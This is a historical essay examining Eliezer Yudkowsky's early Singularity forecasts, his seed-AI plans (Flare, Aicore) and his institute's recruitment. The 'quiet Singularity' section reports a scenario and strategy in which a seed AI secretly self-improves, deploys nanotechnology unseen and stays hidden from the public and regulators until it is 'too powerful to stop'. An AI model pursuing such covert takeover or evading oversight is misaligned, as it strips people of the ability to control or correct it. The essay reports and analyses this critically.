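In January 2001 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he had moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. In *What's in store for 2008?*, Fehlinger (2001) asked whether Yudkowsky expected a software breakthrough on slightly better computers or a radical change in hardware. Fehlinger also remembered a date of 2035, which appears in *Staring Into the Singularity* as Yudkowsky's approximate date for human-equivalent computers if progress continued at the old rate. Fehlinger expected desktop computers in 2008 to run at about 10 gigahertz, and doubted that all the computers on the planet together would then match the complexity of living brains.

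Yudkowsky replied within three hours, on 17 January, and gave four reasons. The main one was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers that work as one. He had previously imagined the whole human race pooling its computers and programming skill to create a seed AI.

Yudkowsky's estimate of the effort required had fallen very fast. In September 1998, according to *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he thought he could produce a transhuman intelligence within five years if he had a computer as powerful as the brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, or in perhaps ten years with much less computing power. At the start of 2000, in *The Plan to Singularity*, he still thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He wanted volunteers and a new software industry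 to share the work, but a year later he thought he could do it himself.

Yudkowsky attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in a design document. He had no working program, so a reader in 2001 could not test whether the design was correct. He had also been confident in 1998, when he thought the job needed far more people and equipment.

Yudkowsky did not count AI's disappointing history against his forecast. He argued in the plan that only one researcher, Douglas Lenat, had ever tried to build an actual mind, so there was "no long history of failure to contend with". Lenat's program Eurisko devised its own rules of thumb and had done well at game-playing and circuit design. This argument removes the most obvious reason to expect a long wait, but it leaves only one program to base a forecast on, and Eurisko had come nowhere near improving itself to human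 level.

Yudkowsky's second reason concerned hardware. He took neurons to run at about 200 hertz, which would allow the brain only about 200 sequential steps per second. He argued that the brain makes up for this by using enormous numbers of neurons at once to do work that a faster machine could do in sequence. He compared it to a 200-hertz processor, which would also need massive parallel power to run a spreadsheet. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

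A factor of 1,000 is ten doublings and a factor of 10,000 is about thirteen, so at 18 months per doubling the cut would bring the date forward by roughly 15 to 20 years, from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. That range includes 2008. Yudkowsky did not publish this calculation, and the match may be a coincidence. But if hardware was what had kept his date at 2025, the claimed cut alone could explain the whole change.

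The slowness of neurons does not show that the cut should be so large. Some of the brain's work is parallel. The retina makes its million detections at the same time, while a serial processor has to make them one by one. Moravec's estimate also already assumed efficient programs. It allowed each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one, so anyone who divides his figure by another 1,000 may be counting part of the saving twice. He did agree with the general idea. In his reply to Sandberg, he described the brain as stuck with very slow components and thought robots with fast serial processors could use better methods.

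Even if the cut was right, it did not support a date of 2008. It reduces Moravec's figure to 10,000 to 100,000 MIPS, or 20 to 200 of the machines AI researchers were using in 1998. A cluster of that size would have been possible in 2001. Hardware would then no longer have been holding AI back, and the date would have depended entirely on how long the software took to write, which no one could estimate from a trend in computer prices.

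The third reason was that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he had expected. To a lesser extent, so had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of interest in the Singularity. The fourth was that he had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, and had started asking how soon he would need to do something to get it done before the Singularity. That question is sensible for planning, but it leads to earlier dates. Someone who thinks an event is equally likely in any year from 2008 to 2020 should be ready by 2008, even though it will probably happen later. Part of the move to 2008 may therefore have reflected caution rather than new evidence.

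### The race against nanotechnology

In an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky explained how he had arrived at a deadline. He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace, nobody intervened and none of the other technologies came first. These dates were in CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") time, which he had also used for AI in 1999. His best guesses were about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. He did not explain where most of them came from.

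Yudkowsky estimated when nanotechnology would arrive by combining Drexler's prediction of 2015, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, with other experts' guesses and later developments. He gave it a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2012. He then moved the 50 per cent date to 2010 or earlier because of reports of breakthroughs and large investments.

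Yudkowsky thought nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world unless someone intervened. He expected powerful organisations to develop them as fast as possible, try to keep them from everyone else, and use them for blackmail or attack. He thought nanoweapons lacked the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. In his view, a superhuman AI could prevent the catastrophe, but on the trends of the time it would arrive ten years too late. He thought investment could close that gap because AI was relatively easy to speed up. He considered uploading practically impossible to develop in time, because it was thirty years behind and harder to speed up.

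Yudkowsky's probabilities help explain why he chose 2010 as the target and preferred 2005. On his first set of figures, an AI finished in 2012 would have had an even chance of arriving before nanotechnology. One finished in 2007 would have had about five chances in six, if nanotechnology was as likely to arrive before 2007 as after 2015. Moving the whole curve two years earlier, in line with his revision, gives an even chance for 2010 and about five in six for 2005. Yudkowsky did not publish this calculation either, but it fits his reasoning closely.

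The argument is about when Yudkowsky needed an AI, and includes no reason to think anyone could build one by then. He knew this, and called a 2005 deadline "damned tenuous". He also made plans in case nanotechnology came before AI, including survival stations in space and a record of AI research that could outlast a nuclear war.

The deadline also depended on nanotechnology causing a catastrophe quickly. Yudkowsky admitted he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and could find no account of nanotechnology's stages of development or how long each would take. If weapons took twenty years to develop after the first working devices, a nanotechnology date of 2010 would put the deadline for AI closer to 2030.

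Nanotechnology could also make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky thought the most effective plan in case nanotechnology came first was to design a seed AI in advance for the immensely powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The seed AI could then make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. Bostrom expected something similar in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of responses. He thought that with adequate hardware the software might follow within a few years, though he said there was no way to be sure. An early date for nanotechnology therefore made both the deadline and the forecast earlier, so a mistake about nanotechnology would have made both wrong.

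Even Kurzweil's reasoning put self-replicating nanotechnology well after 2010. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said it was a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that this was reasonable at the 2001 rate of progress. But he expected progress to accelerate, so that a century's worth at that rate would take only 25 calendar years, which implies a date of about 2026.

### Objections in the 1998 debate

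Most of the arguments against an early date were available before Yudkowsky gave one. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson described inviting scientists and writers, including Good, Minsky, Drexler and Moravec, to comment on Vinge's idea. An open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

Hanson's own contribution to the collected comments addressed the claim that smarter machines would produce still smarter machines ever faster. Suppose an engineer redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, and each further 1 per cent is as hard as the last. Since the engineer works faster every time, its intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. Hanson thought the gains would not be equally hard, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve more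 slowly as they gain experience. He wrote that computers had made chip designers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because "their design tasks got harder" as the engineers got smarter.

On the mailing list, Hanson applied this to the calculation in *Staring Into the Singularity*. In that calculation, as in Worley's example, once machines take over chip research, each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the one before, so they reach infinite speed about four years after they start. Hanson replied that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how quickly computers improved. He did not expect the doubling time to halve if the number of computer researchers doubled the next year.

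Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was not plausible as it stood. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. His main answer was that human history is a poor guide to what happens once technology can improve the minds that make it, because Hanson's evidence came from people whose tools improved while their brains stayed the same. This is a fair reply, but it gives no reason to think that a self-improving program would escape diminishing returns. Yudkowsky himself later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key issue was the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence.

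The problem was especially serious for a date like 2008, because a seed AI has to improve itself from below human level. If its easy gains ran out early, it would stop improving, and its programmers would have to do the remaining work. Yudkowsky's analysis also relied on a few big wins, which one person might find by 2008. Hanson thought progress in AI depended on many small insights that take years of experience to accumulate, and one person could hardly find thousands of them by then.

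Other critics doubted that speed would be enough. Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, pointed out in the comments that human researchers already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to raise it. A machine that thought faster would still have to wait for the results of experiments. He expected a "Surge, not a Singularity". Alexander Chislenko, another contributor, argued that if programmers could model a small insect now, a millionfold increase in memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects". He thought anything more advanced would require better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or computers would have to evolve.

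Vinge took the software problem seriously. In his replies, he imagined someone in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had never happened, and suggested "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the best software anyone can write improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. A thousandfold increase in hardware might then give ten steps of improvement and a millionfold increase only twenty, so exponential growth in computing would produce only steady progress in software. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, but when he ranked the possible outcomes that September, a failure to manage the complexity of software came second, behind a very fast take-off.

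Yudkowsky's answer to the software problem was hard to examine. He insisted that people could debate the Singularity usefully only through specific models, and that nobody could support or challenge the idea of a seed AI without a particular design. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's own analysis rested on unusual assumptions and seemed opaque, so that anyone discussing it spent more time trying to understand Yudkowsky's concept of the Singularity than Vinge's. Yudkowsky wrote that he believed the Singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it."

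Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was good and almost inevitable. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with his comments and took that as a reason to be careful. He noted that many successful ideologies had made the same two claims whether or not they were true, though he added that sometimes they are.

### Which steps failed

The nanotechnology forecast was wrong. By 2010 nobody had built the general-purpose molecular machines Yudkowsky feared, nor had anyone by 2020, when his 95 per cent range ended. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* later gave 2030 or even 2040 as a better estimate, because the well-funded effort that might have produced early prototypes within a decade was not going to happen. Without nanotechnology, there was no race to win by 2010 and there were no nanocomputers on which to run a crude seed AI.

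The hardware trend held up much better. According to Moravec's 2004 account, several supercomputers had passed 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s. That matched his 1980s estimate for the brain, but was only a tenth of his later one. Yudkowsky eventually used Moravec as an example of what was wrong with the method. According to an essay on that critique, reposted under the title *Hans Moravec*, Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010 got the growth in processing power "almost exactly right". The forecast was wrong about human-level AI, which did not arrive with the faster computers.

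The 2008 date failed mainly because Yudkowsky did not know how to write the software. He had allowed for this in a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, writing that if seed AI proved less tractable than he expected, the slower strategy of building a whole AI industry would still be "a valid fallback plan". The missed date does not show whether he was right to cut the brain's computing requirements by a factor of 1,000 or more. Testing that would have required a program that could think like a human on a small cluster, and nobody had one by 2008.

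## How did an early date shape the design of the project?

In January 2000 Yudkowsky proposed starting an AI industry to build a seed AI by 2010, because he thought a private team would be too slow. By September he had switched to a private team, still hoping to finish by about the same time. The date explains much of the hurry in his plans and some unusual precautions. The size of the project depended more on how much work he thought building a mind would take, and that estimate changed within months.

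### Working backwards from a seed AI

Yudkowsky began by describing the last stage of the project, building a seed AI. In September 1998, during the Extropians' discussion of Vinge's ideas, he released a half-finished draft of a document on how to do it (Yudkowsky, 1998, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*). When a list member asked in June 1999 whether he had begun to build the AI, Yudkowsky replied that he first had to make sure there would be an Internet that could run it and a community of programmers who could write it.

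By then Yudkowsky thought he had found a route to the Singularity. On 28 April 1999 he had noticed that Flare, a programming language he was inventing, might lead to a program able to rewrite its own code, and that such a program might lead to the Singularity. In late June he told the list that he had started to map an incremental path from the software industry of the day to his seed AI. He published the result, *The Plan to Singularity*, on 1 January 2000. His announcement that day, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), gave 2010 as the target date, provided that work began soon. He had worked backwards from the seed AI to what would have to come before it, so the plan begins with a programming language.

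### A language, an architecture and an industry

In most programs, the reasons behind the code exist only in the programmer's head, or at best in notes for other people. An AI that has to improve its own code needs those reasons too. The Flare programming language would store programs in XML, a format that labels every piece of information and lets anyone add new labelled pieces without disturbing the others. A person or an AI could then attach notes to any part of a program, for example to explain what a step was for. In January 2000 Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on the language but no finished design, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware", the promotion of software that does not exist.

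Aicore was the framework for the AI. It would supply general skills such as planning, prediction and the analysis of causes, and programmers would add a domain module, or "domdule", for each subject they wanted it to handle. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a module for analysing a company's cash flow would represent the relevant figures, notice simple facts about them such as similarities and sequences, understand how those facts bore on a goal, and eventually invent a plan that met the goal. An AI that had already learned to look for anomalies in another subject would, with a little experience, look for them in the cash flow too. The first version, Aicore One, would lack most of what a seed AI needs to redesign itself. Yudkowsky wanted it to match or exceed Eurisko, and meant to write it in Python until Flare was ready.

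Yudkowsky expected an industry to form around Aicore because it would save companies money. Earlier AI ventures had promised to replace human experts, which he thought was a risky promise. He preferred to offer AI as a quiet aid to programmers. It would find bugs at first and later give the programs themselves some common sense. He compared a programmer to a blind painter, because the human brain has a part specialised for vision but none for code. An AI with a module for code would have the missing sense. By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a large saving there would give companies a strong reason to adopt Aicore and improve it. Aicore would also be open-source, so anyone could read, use and change its code. Volunteers would help test and extend it, as they had with the Linux operating system, and the seed AI project could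 draw on their work.

Later stages would turn this programming tool into a mind. Yudkowsky set out the main ones in roughly this order:

| Stage | What it would add | Timing in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Flare Zero | A simplified version of the language | Public release after six months to a year; good enough for AI work after one to two years |
| Aicore One | An AI framework at least on the level of Eurisko | Impressive results after two to three years; a version for businesses about a year later |
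| Flare One and Flare Two | The full language, then a version with Aicore built in | Probably at least a year between them |
| Aicore Two | A worldwide pool through which AIs share what they learn | No date |
| Self-optimising compiler | An AI that can read and improve its own code | After Flare and Aicore have been in use for a few years |
| Aicore Three | An AI that links its own modules together | No date |
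| Elisson | The seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 |

The self-optimising compiler, an idea Yudkowsky credited to another Singularitarian thinker, Dan Clemmensen, mattered most to the later stages. A compiler translates a program from human-readable code into instructions for a processor. Yudkowsky expected an AI with good modules for Flare to translate in both directions and to make programs faster as it did so. The AI would then have access to all of its own code. He doubted that this would be enough for a Singularity without creativity from Elisson, because an AI might become superb at coding tricks and still be unable to do scientific research.

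He also had doubts about the worldwide pool. He wondered whether the AIs would find all the easy improvements in the first two days, after which nothing interesting would happen and people would have no reason to take part. In 1998, Hanson had made much the same objection to self-improving machines in general. Yudkowsky treated it as a commercial risk to one stage of the plan, but it applies just as well to the seed AI at the end.

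Yudkowsky called all his development times wild guesses and saw no point in scheduling anything beyond the first versions of Flare and Aicore. He did not expect Aicore to have many users for at least four years, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". If an AI boom was under way by then, he thought the project could do the rest in six years. A 2010 deadline leaves exactly six years after the first four, so the figure looks like the time available rather than an estimate of the time required. The work left for those six years included by far the hardest parts, which were the self-optimising compiler, two more versions of Aicore and the seed AI.

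The Institute planned to run Elisson on the best hardware it could get once the program showed signs of being able to reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky hoped that a machine in the Institute's basement would be enough, or else a supercomputer rented for a few days for a couple of million dollars. If no existing machine was powerful enough, the team would continue its research and try again when a better one appeared.

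### What the deadline changed

Yudkowsky argued for an AI industry mainly because it would be faster. The World Wide Web had grown very fast because a few people built the core technology and the rest of the world supplied the content, and he wanted AI to grow the same way. He wrote that a private effort probably wouldn't reach that speed. He also argued, regardless of the date, that a mind was so complex that a closed project would spend all its money on a few simple algorithms and basic tools. He thought a couple of dozen staff with unlimited time would probably be enough, though even they would have had volunteers to help. Without a deadline, he would probably still have wanted open-source software, but would have had much less need of an industry.

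The deadline was also a reason not to start a company. Yudkowsky expected a start-up to take years and to have a 90 per cent chance of failing, and he feared that by the time it could turn to the real project, "the planet will probably have fried". He also expected investors to insist on owning the architecture. He reckoned that a proprietary project would have ten full-time developers, while an open one might have one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers.

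Yudkowsky's policy on patents shows the influence of the date most clearly. American patents lasted twenty years, and he pointed out that a patent on an algorithm that every mind needs would still be in force when nanotechnological war became possible. He thought even a five-year patent would cause too much delay. He therefore proposed a licence called "patentleft", under which anyone who built on Aicore would automatically let open-source projects use any patented invention that resulted. If the licence failed in court, programmers overseas would write the disputed modules and users' computers would download them from there. He worked out these legal defences before he had finished designing either piece of software.

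The date explains less about Yudkowsky's choice of AI over improving the human brain. He ruled out uploading because it was too far off and too hard to speed up, but the dates in the plan don't explain why he preferred AI to other kinds of enhancement. He expected headbands linking the brain to a computer by 2020, the same year as AI, and adults re-engineered for greater rationality by 2015. His case for AI therefore had to rest on how easily money could speed it up, and on his belief that AI was easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence.

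Yudkowsky held that belief before he finished the plan. In July 1999 den Otter called the AI approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal" and wanted everyone involved in the project to upload at the same time. Yudkowsky answered that he had used almost the same words about attempts to stop or slow the Singularity. When den Otter suggested that programming a sentient AI might not be so easy, Yudkowsky said he was claiming only that it was easier than uploading.

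Yudkowsky wanted to put most of the early resources into Flare, even though Aicore was on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines how soon a project can finish, and Flare was not. Flare was easier to build and much easier to explain, so it could give the Institute an early success and a supply of interested programmers. He admitted to feeling guilty about spending time on anything except AI. For a project in a race, this order makes sense only if recruiting an industry was the quickest way to a seed AI, because a team that meant to do the work itself would have started with Aicore.

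Yudkowsky thought that going from almost nothing to a seed AI by 2010 could put enormous stress on the economy. He therefore wanted the project to favour uses that would help people adapt, such as teaching, and to avoid hurrying those that might cause mass unemployment. He planned to build AI teachers once later versions of Aicore made them practical, or sooner if nobody would fund anything else.

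The plans for losing the race went beyond survival stations and a seed AI for nanocomputers. Yudkowsky considered attaching tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons, hoping to make the volunteer clever enough to write the seed AI or deal with the crisis. He recognized that devices safe to use inside a body would probably arrive later than weapons. He also wanted nanotechnology companies such as Zyvex to know the Singularitarians in advance, so that they would have early access to a breakthrough. All of these plans came from the deadline, since an AI project with no dangerous rival would not need a refuge in space.

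### A quiet Singularity

In *The next 100 months* (October 1999), Yudkowsky described how he hoped the last stage would go. In his scenario, little happens until 2007. By then, people worldwide lend their computers' spare processing power to a charity on the eighth of each month, a custom the Singularity Institute began. The Institute asks to use the January 2008 session. At 9 a.m. Eastern time on 8 January, the seed AI gets past a bottleneck and starts to rewrite itself, and the only sign of this is on a screen in one room.

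By ten o'clock the AI is using a small laboratory in the Institute's basement to make an assembler, a nanotech machine that can build copies of itself. By eleven the copies are spreading unseen through the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity happens worldwide. The Institute's fictional opponent, the "Terrahuman Foundation", put out its usual press release months earlier and suspects nothing. Yudkowsky ended by saying that this was how "we ought to run things".

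Less than three months later, Yudkowsky kept most of this in the plan, including the basement laboratory, but dropped the idea of running the AI on the world's spare computers. He said a program spread across the Internet would be a tempting target for regulators and protesters and could go wrong in too many ways, while a rented supercomputer would attract less attention. He also wanted the project to keep copies of its work in several countries and to be able to move to Australia or China, or continue anonymously, if the United States restricted AI research.

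Yudkowsky had two reasons to avoid publicity. The first was the deadline, because a ban would have delayed a project that had no time to spare. The second was his theory of intelligence. He expected a self-improving AI to pass through the human level quickly, so a few days on a rented machine might be enough, and the public need not hear of the AI until it was too powerful to stop. If it stayed at the human level, he thought the Institute would probably have to announce it and hope for the best. Someone who expected the same fast rise in 2060 would have had similar reasons for secrecy.

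Secrecy was hard to combine with building an industry. Software that changed how companies everywhere wrote programs would attract journalists and politicians, and Yudkowsky also hoped to make the Singularity Silicon Valley's favourite cause. In the plan, he asked whether there was a path on which only technology enthusiasts took the Singularity seriously, and answered, "Probably not." The conflict is hard to see in the scenario because almost nothing happens in it for eight years. A small private team would have avoided the conflict, although he gave a different reason when he changed course.

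### The same deadline with a private team

On 18 May 2000, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) released a new 180-kilobyte version of his design for a seed AI. He said it covered both how to build a general intelligence and the special problems of an AI that modifies itself. He told readers that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived", though he said the published part was only a beginning.

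Hal Finney, a member of the Extropians list, asked whether the module for code would be more than an optimising compiler, which programmers already had. He argued that to make more than small local improvements, it would need a deep understanding of what the code was for, which a fragment of a mind could not have. Dan Fabulich (2000) replied on the list that the module could not give itself anything to do, but he thought it could do part of the work if the rest of the mind was there to direct it. This may answer the objection for the seed AI, but not for the industry, because Yudkowsky had planned to give programmers the code module years before the rest of the mind existed. If Finney was right, the module would have offered its first users little beyond what they already had.

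The plan changed soon after the Singularity Institute's founding in July. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky declared large parts of the plan obsolete on 1 September 2000, eight months after publishing it. He wrote in a note at the top of the plan that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not currently intend to develop its AI as open-source software. The long sequence of Flares and Aicores had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design. He attributed this largely to a better understanding of seed AI.

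Yudkowsky did not mention a later deadline, and in 2001 the Institute hoped to finish around 2008. So he went from planning a worldwide industry to planning a small team while the time available stayed the same or got shorter. The date cannot by itself explain both designs, since in January he had used it to argue that a private effort would be too slow. His estimate of the work had changed. When he thought no single project could build a mind, he needed an industry to do most of the programming. Once he thought a private team could build one, the four years he had allowed for attracting users became an unnecessary delay.

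He then moved his forecast for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008, mainly because he believed he could build the AI himself. The theory behind the smaller project also led to this earlier date, so the 2008 forecast was not the reason for choosing a small team.

Dropping the industry removed an early outside test of the project's theory of the mind, a drawback Yudkowsky did not discuss in his note. Under the original plan, programmers and companies would have tried out Aicore within a few years. If its theory was wrong, they would probably have found it useless and stopped using it. A private team working directly on a seed AI had no such users and no program yet to test, so it had to rely on its own judgement of the theory for longer.

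The change also weakened a safeguard. In the plan, Yudkowsky had described a nightmare in which the Institute's board lost its nerve when the seed AI was almost ready, or insisted on unworkable changes to its design. He wanted the engineers to be able to resign together, take the public code with them and start a new institute. He also wanted the accounts, salaries and other records to be as open as possible, to make a new institute easier to set up. If the code was private, the engineers would need the board's permission or some other legal right to take it.

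### What became of Flare

The Institute kept Flare after it gave up the industry, but for a narrower purpose. In July 2001 a notice to programmers, *PROJ: Flare*, presented it as a language that the Institute wanted for its own AI and as a more powerful programming tool in general. Later that month, Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *Fwd: flare announcement* that the project had formally launched and that the board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin to lead it. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) reported the launch the same day and included Yudkowsky's explanation that, in Flare, an AI would be able to examine and alter its own code.

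In *Goals of Flare* (2001), under the heading "Earth needs Flare", the Singularity Institute predicted that programmers would use the language to solve problems that they could not realistically solve in any other. In its overview of the project, the Singularity Institute (2001) said that the team was still working on the design and specification and hoped to write the first line of code in late August. Unlike the AI, Flare would be open-source, under a licence adapted from Python's.

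By this stage the AI project did not depend on Flare. The Singularity Institute thought there would probably be no production-quality version when work on the AI's code began, so the programmers would probably have to write at least the prototype in Python, then switch to Flare as soon as they could. This made sense if they wanted to finish by 2008, but it left Flare without either of its main uses, because the industry was gone and the AI would start without it.

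The Flare Project website lists a team of five. Myshkin managed the project, Yudkowsky worked on the specifications and architecture, and Mike Li, Michael Baj and Richard Walker were its other architect and engineers. In a guide to the language's features, the project replaced Flare Zero, One and Two with levels that described how much of the language a version supported. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute cancelled Flare in 2003 because of technical challenges and shifting priorities.

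The known results are design documents, including overviews of the project and the language, lists of features and a guide to the language's idioms. The Flare Project website still describes a "current proposed design". The team may also have written some code, but these documents contain no sign of a finished language.

In January 2000 Yudkowsky called Flare Zero the easiest and most conventional project in the plan, and allowed one to two years for a version stable enough for AI work. Counting from the launch in July 2001, the two years ended in July 2003. Flare's failure is a poor sign for the harder stages, which he had fitted into the remaining six years. It is weaker evidence about the original strategy, because the Institute had much less reason to finish Flare once it no longer wanted an industry.

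## How did it shape recruitment and careers?

When Yudkowsky gave up the idea of an AI industry, he changed whom he wanted to recruit. In January 2000 he hoped for a thousand volunteers on an open-source project. Two or three years later he wanted a few people of extraordinary ability and was deliberately discouraging everyone else. By May 2004 the institute had confirmed only one team member besides Yudkowsky, and it increasingly relied on methods that would take years to produce researchers. Predictions of an early Singularity changed how some people talked about mortgages and retirement, but there is little evidence that anyone gave up a degree, a job or a pension because of them.

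### A thousand readers for each helper

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed to recruit people through articles about the Singularity. Readers would look up a website mentioned in an article and get in touch if the idea appealed to them. He had decided against approaching well-known people directly because most of those he wanted preferred to make the first contact themselves. He had already been writing such websites, unpaid, for three years.

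He assumed it would take at least 1,000 readers to produce one "helpful Singularitarian", meaning someone likely to do something in the early stages and not just approve. This rough estimate was based on the response to one of his own sites and counted only people who actually read the text, not web hits or unread magazines. He thought readers already comfortable with radical technology would produce about ten times as many helpers, or one in every hundred, so he wanted to begin with the technology site Slashdot, the magazine *Mondo 2000* and two science-fiction magazines.

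At these rates, the roughly 2,000 people who posted to the Extropians list over eight years would have produced between two and twenty helpers. Even a very successful article would have recruited few people, and Yudkowsky wanted particular kinds of people.

Yudkowsky planned three layers of writing so that newcomers would not meet the strangest ideas first. An introductory article might mention AI and nanotechnology but leave out godlike machines. It would lead to more advanced websites, and those would lead to documents for committed readers. He thought these omissions were honest only if readers who went on to the whole story would not feel lied to. He also wanted articles to present the Singularity as an altruistic quest. Technology enthusiasts had read plenty about nanotechnology and AI, but few writers had appealed to their idealism.

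Fehlinger, who questioned Yudkowsky about 2008, was one of these readers. He found the websites in 1997 and was "instantly recruited as an agent of memetic replication", meaning that he tried to spread their ideas. He had little success, even with other programmers, and was disappointed by how few of them were true technophiles. His experience is consistent with Yudkowsky's low estimate, though one person's attempts can't confirm a rate of one in a thousand.

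Yudkowsky first wanted to recruit founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers". He was especially keen to find a founder because he was "extremely reluctant" to be one. He saw his own job as building the AI and thought he lacked the personality to run an organisation. Ideally, the founder would have drive, charisma, high intelligence, writing ability and dedication to the Singularity, but he would consider people who fell short. Despite his reluctance, he was one of the institute's three founders seven months later.

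He looked to cognitive science and programming for research talent. He thought academic AI was still held back by ideas from the 1950s, when researchers had to believe that very small programs could be intelligent. He did not expect to need another genius, because he believed his existing ideas were enough to carry out the plan. If he turned out not to be good enough himself, he thought the only remedy was to search as widely as possible for someone who was.

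Yudkowsky preferred paid staff to volunteers for anything that took a lot of time. He regarded creating the Singularity as as valid a job as running a factory, and saw no reason why people should suffer for doing it. He also thought that asking volunteers for difficult sacrifices used up their willpower to make up for a lack of money, which he wanted to do only as a last resort.

This was part of a general rule against depending on heroic effort. Yudkowsky considered a plan solid if it needed about 50 per cent of what people could give, fragile if it needed 90 per cent, and unworkable if it needed everything. People already working sixteen-hour days would have no effort to spare when something went wrong. Even with a ten-year deadline, he thought exhausting the programmers would make a project less likely to finish. He made an exception for brilliance, which he thought building a mind would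 require.

Recruits could also hope to get rich. Yudkowsky expected the new industry to need consultants, trainers and company directors, and pointed to the programmer Eric Raymond, whose 0.3 per cent share of a Linux company had suddenly become worth $36 million. He warned that anyone who put such profits first would probably wreck the project. But he could name "at least three potential part-time volunteers", and expected to have very little time for the work himself unless someone funded him.

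### Programmers for a small team

After the institute dropped open-source development, it could no longer hope to attract many volunteers with working code. In July 2001, in *question for the singularity institute people*, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the method didn't suit general AI. He argued that open-source projects did best when programmers already understood what they were making, as with Linux, which copied an existing kind of operating system. They also needed an early program that did something interesting, and an AI might require a great deal of code before it did anything. Volunteers also worked in loose coordination, while the early stages of an AI would probably need "a very tightly knit team".

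In another message in the exchange, Yudkowsky added that everyone on the team would need "continuous creativity and deep understanding". Programmers usually divide a large project into parts so that each of them can work on one part without knowing how the others work internally. Yudkowsky thought little of a mind could be divided this way. A part-time volunteer might take on the few separable pieces, but the rest had to go to people who understood the whole design. If that was right, hiring more ordinary programmers would not speed up the work much, because few of them could do the central part.

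Yudkowsky turned this argument into job requirements in "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", a web page he wrote in about 2002 or 2003. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), a blog post on whether the page should count against his later work, quotes several passages. In them, Yudkowsky wrote that there might be a limited number of places for "nongeniuses", who would do the separable tasks and face very tight competition. They would need programming ability, experience and steady output, and some cognitive science would help. A doctorate in AI would not help, and he was tempted to call one "negatively useful", though he was willing to forgive applicants for having one.

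He explained that he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away". He also believed it was true, but thought anyone he would eventually hire could have worked most of it out from a hint.

A discouraging page saves a tiny organisation from reading hopeless applications, but it works well only if the people it discourages are unsuitable. A very capable person who doubts their talent may give up, while a less capable but confident person applies. Yudkowsky was also asking readers to judge whether they were geniuses at a task nobody had ever done.

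Later reports suggest that the institute lost some good candidates to self-doubt. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, wrote that "more than one brilliant, capable person" had not contacted the institute because they weren't sure they were good enough. Some LessWrong readers who discussed the same problem blamed the page, though Salamon did not. One said the page had discouraged them from thinking they could be useful, and that they had only now applied. Another said that they and almost everyone they had asked outside the institute had the impression that it only had use for donors and elite programmers.

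Yudkowsky replied that the page was meant for people who wanted to build the AI itself, not for everyone who might work at the institute. He agreed that it needed updating and said he had not looked at it for a long time. Nobody knows how many people it put off, since those who lost interest for good had no reason to join the discussion.

Yudkowsky explained that the best programmers on Earth might not be good enough, then announced that the team would probably work in Java, a common business language. Readers also found this odd. He told them he had expected to start coding within a few years, and had thought Java would by then be the best-tested language that ran fast enough on many processors. He now laughed at the "few years". He had also expected a much larger program, and no longer thought of AI as mainly a coding problem. In this case the early date had directly affected what he told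 applicants, because he was hiring programmers for work he thought was about to begin.

The page was still hurting Yudkowsky's reputation more than a decade later. According to *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, a machine-learning researcher cited it in 2017 as clearly the work of a crank and thought poorly of everything connected with Yudkowsky. The post's author had at first taken the page for a parody. When asked about it, Yudkowsky compared it to an old scientific paper whose conclusions were out of date, not to one he would retract. This was one researcher's reaction, but the institute later wanted to persuade people in that profession.

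In May 2004 the institute still had only "two confirmed team members, including Eliezer Yudkowsky", according to Emerson (2004) in *The SIAI Voice*. Tyler Emerson, who had become executive director that March, wrote that the AI's design was nearly complete and that the institute could begin to form a team, but would not start building until it had a sufficient theory of how to make the AI safe. He called finding developers a top priority and said suitable volunteers might be able to start immediately.

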